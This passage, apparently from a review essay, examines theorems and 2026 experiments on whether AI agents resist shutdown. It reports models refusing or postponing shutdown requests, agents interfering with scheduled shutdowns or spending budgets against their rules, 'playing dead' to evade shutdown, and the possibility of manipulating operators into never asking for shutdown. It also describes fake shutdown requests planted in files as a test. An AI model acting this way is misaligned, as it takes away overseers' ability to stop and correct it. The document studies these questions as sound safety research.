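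The proof swaps the rewards of two states. Suppose a goal gives the agent a one-time reward of 5 for shutting down and a reward of 1 for each visit to another state, which it can visit repeatedly. The agent discounts later visits, so all of them together are worth 3, and it shuts down. After the swap, shutting down is worth 1 and the visits are worth 15, so the agent stays on.

The swap works whenever the visits count for more than 1 in total. If n states meet this condition, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. These counterparts all differ because each swap moves the large shutdown reward to a different state. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour staying on. This fraction is half if n is 1 and 90 per cent if n is 9.

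The agent's patience determines how many states qualify. Suppose the agent can reach a state on its tenth step and then stay there. With a discount factor of 0.8, its discounted visits to that state total only 0.67, so the swap doesn't work. With a discount factor of 0.9, they total 3.9.

Krakovna and Kramár assume that training picks the agent's goal at random from the compatible ones, which lets them treat a share of goals as a probability. They list this among the simplifications they would like others to relax, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. They also assume that no reward is negative, which excludes agents like Martin and colleagues' shutdown-seeking design.

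If the result held for real systems, it would give a reason to expect agents to prefer to keep running, which the First Theorem doesn't. But it couldn't show that training produces agents with complete preferences, because Krakovna and Kramár assume Completeness from the start. Their agent maximises expected discounted reward, and any agent that does so has complete preferences.

### What counting goals leaves out

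Thorstad rejects the assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random. Under that assumption, each additional way to behave badly makes an agent less likely to behave well. For example, an agent that finds an unattended pet snake would be less likely to walk away if it could steal the snake, kill it or scare children with it than if it could only steal it. He thinks language models could instead learn to honour shutdown requests in new situations, just as they learn not to steal. He accepts that current training may include too few such requests, but the theorem provides no evidence about that.

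The CoinRun result partly supports him. The agent learned a goal that was wrong but simple. Its behaviour in training was equally consistent with a goal of going to the end of every level it had seen and standing still in all others, but it didn't learn that goal. The example shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not that the goal is random.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad criticises an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which Krakovna and Kramár built. Roughly, the theorem is that if one action leaves more options open than another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown leaves the fewest options open because the agent then stays off.

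Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of the rewards favour going there. Developers could then make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems too easy, it is presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off. In that case, counting the states an action leads to does little to predict whether the agent will take it.

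Thorstad expects many of his remarks to apply to later theorems, and this one seems to apply to Krakovna and Kramár's. Suppose their model has one state in which the agent keeps working in an office, so that at least half of the compatible goals favour staying on. A modeller who described the office as nine separate rooms would raise that minimum to 90 per cent without changing the agent or its training.

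He also argues that the values an agent could have had reveal little about how it will behave. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, especially if the options also include blackmail and murder, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became a criminal.

Even if the shares aren't probabilities, good behaviour in training can't guarantee that an agent will shut down in a completely different situation, because some goal that fits the training equally well would lead it to stay on. How likely an agent is to learn such a goal depends on how learning systems generalise, which neither theorem models.

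### When willingness to shut down carries over

In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Krakovna and two other researchers considered new situations that closely resemble the old ones. They compare two environments by their rewards and by where each action leads. Suppose, for example, that in the first environment, every policy within 0.1 of the best possible value reaches shutdown in at most 20 steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within 0.05 of the best possible value reaches shutdown in at most 21 steps on average.

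The theorem has one important exception, which arises when the new environment contains a state that is almost identical to shutdown but that the agent can leave. The agent could then "play dead" by staying in that state for a long time before going back to work. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can provably create such a state, after which nearly optimal policies never shut down.

Even without this exception, the guarantee is limited. "Sufficiently similar" may mean almost identical, and an agent that resists shutdown for a while before giving in still counts as safe. Someone also has to know which reward function the agent is pursuing, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has learned the wrong goal without anyone noticing. A second theorem avoids this requirement by treating a language model as a fixed policy. It limits how quickly the model's probability of shutting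 down can fall as its inputs change, but again the changes may have to be impractically small.

The stability result is compatible with Krakovna and Kramár's result because it covers agents in situations barely different from training, while theirs covers agents in entirely different situations. A language model given a new job is somewhere in between, so researchers have to test what it does.

### Shutdown requests in the middle of a task

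*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest large test of whether agents stop when asked. It cut off records of AI agents doing software work partway through, added a shutdown request and recorded how a model responded. The records covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench 2, and real developers' conversations with coding agents from SWE-chat. Seven models, six versions of the request and ten points of interruption made 63,000 tests in total.

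The model could stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it, and it could first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from its operator. Postponing, refusing or continuing to work counted as non-compliance. Across the seven models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run a smaller version on the two benchmarks without the signature check, with 300 requests per model on each. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model didn't comply with.

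| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
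| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

Some of the non-compliance without the check may have been sensible caution, since anyone could have written the message and an outsider can easily switch off a model that readily obeys unsigned requests. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests, which the agents should have ignored, in files and data that the agents read during their work. Qwen ignored all 32 and Fable 5 ignored all but one, but Gemini stopped for 26.

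Doubt about who sent the request can't explain every case, because 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of all non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model prioritised the task. In another 18.5 per cent, it agreed to stop but then chose the action for postponing, which looks more like a mistake about the options than resistance. The instructions also listed postponing and refusing among the available actions, so a model could have thought they were permitted.

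The models' behaviour also changed over the course of a task. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 per cent for the earliest interruptions to 2.9 per cent for the latest, mostly because it described fewer requests as suspicious. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. Models on that benchmark more often claimed to be nearly finished when the interruption came late, as one would expect if they were reluctant to abandon the work at that point.

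A model might behave better if it recognises a test. Two other AI models judged how likely the transcripts were to come from a test. They gave the benchmark transcripts an average probability of at least 0.95 and the SWE-chat transcripts 0.79, about the same as the 0.81 they gave transcripts from real use. The low rates on SWE-chat are therefore harder to attribute to models recognising a test, although the judges' impressions may differ from those of the models being tested.

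### Breaking a rule to finish the job

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) tested whether agents would take a useful shortcut that their instructions ruled out. The study gave ten models seven realistic jobs, each in eight versions, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. In some jobs, the shortcut was to interfere with the scheduled shutdown of a computer or a training run. In others, it was something unrelated to shutdown, such as spending another team's budget without approval.

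The agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. This figure covers every kind of shortcut, so it isn't a rate of shutdown resistance. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

Comparing the versions helps explain why agents did this. Agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the approved way of finishing the job was open, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked the approved way. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. In two further versions, the rules allowed the shortcut, and agents used it in about 8 per cent of runs when it helped with the job and in under 1 per cent when it didn't.

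This pattern fits the argument from instrumental convergence, but even with the approved way blocked, the agents took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five. A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the jobs where shortcuts were most common. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with the approved way blocked, but in only 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user's intentions.

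### The 2025 models and clearer instructions

Shutdown resistance had looked much more common in models from 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

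How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when they also said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

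A team at Google DeepMind then made the instructions clearer still by telling three leading models that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to ask for the next problem. Thorstad reports that this removed the resistance. The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. A model strongly attached to its own survival should have resisted more when it learned this, so the result counts against attributing the resistance to such an attachment.

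These findings weaken the original figures as evidence of self-preservation, but the behaviour can still do harm. People often give incomplete instructions, and an agent that puts its task first when instructions are unclear may keep working when they want it to stop.

### What a test can reveal about the theorems

A model that stops resisting shutdown when given clearer instructions may still have had a preference about shutdown, even if it had misunderstood the original instructions. If it resisted because it believed its task came first, it behaved much as the instrumental argument predicts. The First Theorem applies to a preference for continuing to run, whether that preference came from training or from a prompt.

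If an agent's goal comes from the prompt, another sentence in the prompt may be enough to change its behaviour, but an agent that learned the goal in training may pursue it whatever the prompt contains. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that came from the prompt, and they warn that models with bad goals from training may resist shutdown more. They suggest testing models deliberately trained to have such goals.

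Their test also covers only the first of Thornley's three requirements, that the agent shut down when told to. The theorems are mainly about the second, that the agent neither prevent nor cause the shutdown request. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown.

A perfect score on a shutdown test wouldn't reveal which of the theorems' conditions a model violates. The model might have a preference against defying requests, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. It might have a preferential gap between longer and shorter runs, which violates Completeness, along with a habit of stopping when asked. Or it might violate none and stop because it treats the request as evidence that carrying on would go badly. These models would behave alike in the test but could differ elsewhere. The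 first might resist shutdown if the task became valuable enough, and the third might ignore a request from someone it considered unreliable.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret too. Without the signature check, Qwen failed to stop in 47.5 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tests. By Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent that sometimes stops and sometimes carries on in the same situation has no preference between the two. But the researchers tried each combination of task and request only once, so Qwen could have had a firm preference in every case, for stopping in about half and for carrying on in the rest.

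To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to repeat the same choice many times and then make carrying on slightly more rewarding, as in the small-improvement test. An agent with a finite dislike of defying requests would start to resist at some point, while one with a large enough preferential gap would keep choosing as before. The experiments on DReST-trained models come closer to this test because they vary what the model stands to gain, but developers trained those models to be neutral, so the results don't show what ordinary training produces.

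### Resistance when a catastrophe is at stake

Thorstad distinguishes between resisting shutdown at all and resisting it when that would be disastrous. His narrower "catastrophic shutdown problem" covers only agents whose actions, if they were not shut down, would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential.

The argument he criticises starts from the claim that current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The next steps are that future systems will too, and that they will resist when their actions would lead to catastrophe. He doubts many people will dispute the first two claims, but he thinks the evidence for the third is weak. In Schlatter and colleagues' study, the models weren't about to harm anyone. It was also one study of one task, and most of the resistance that remained when models were told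 to comply came from Grok 4. The DeepMind team removed the resistance with clearer instructions.

The 2026 tests partly answer the complaint about a single task, since they cover many tasks and still find some non-compliance. But they also support Thorstad's view that resistance isn't widespread, at least when a request is clear and the agent can verify it. His point about Grok 4 is less convincing because it holds only for models that were instructed to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted.

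None of these tests involves a catastrophe, so they provide little direct evidence for or against the third claim. They are still relevant because an agent may not recognise that its work is dangerous. If it believes the job is routine, it may treat an urgent order to stop like any other interruption, and how it has handled ordinary interruptions is then a reasonable guide to what it will do. Thorstad would reply that an emphatic warning gives the agent reason to think the job isn't routine. Researchers could test this in a simulation by giving an agent a task that seems harmless but isn't, and varying how credible the warning is and how much of the task remains.
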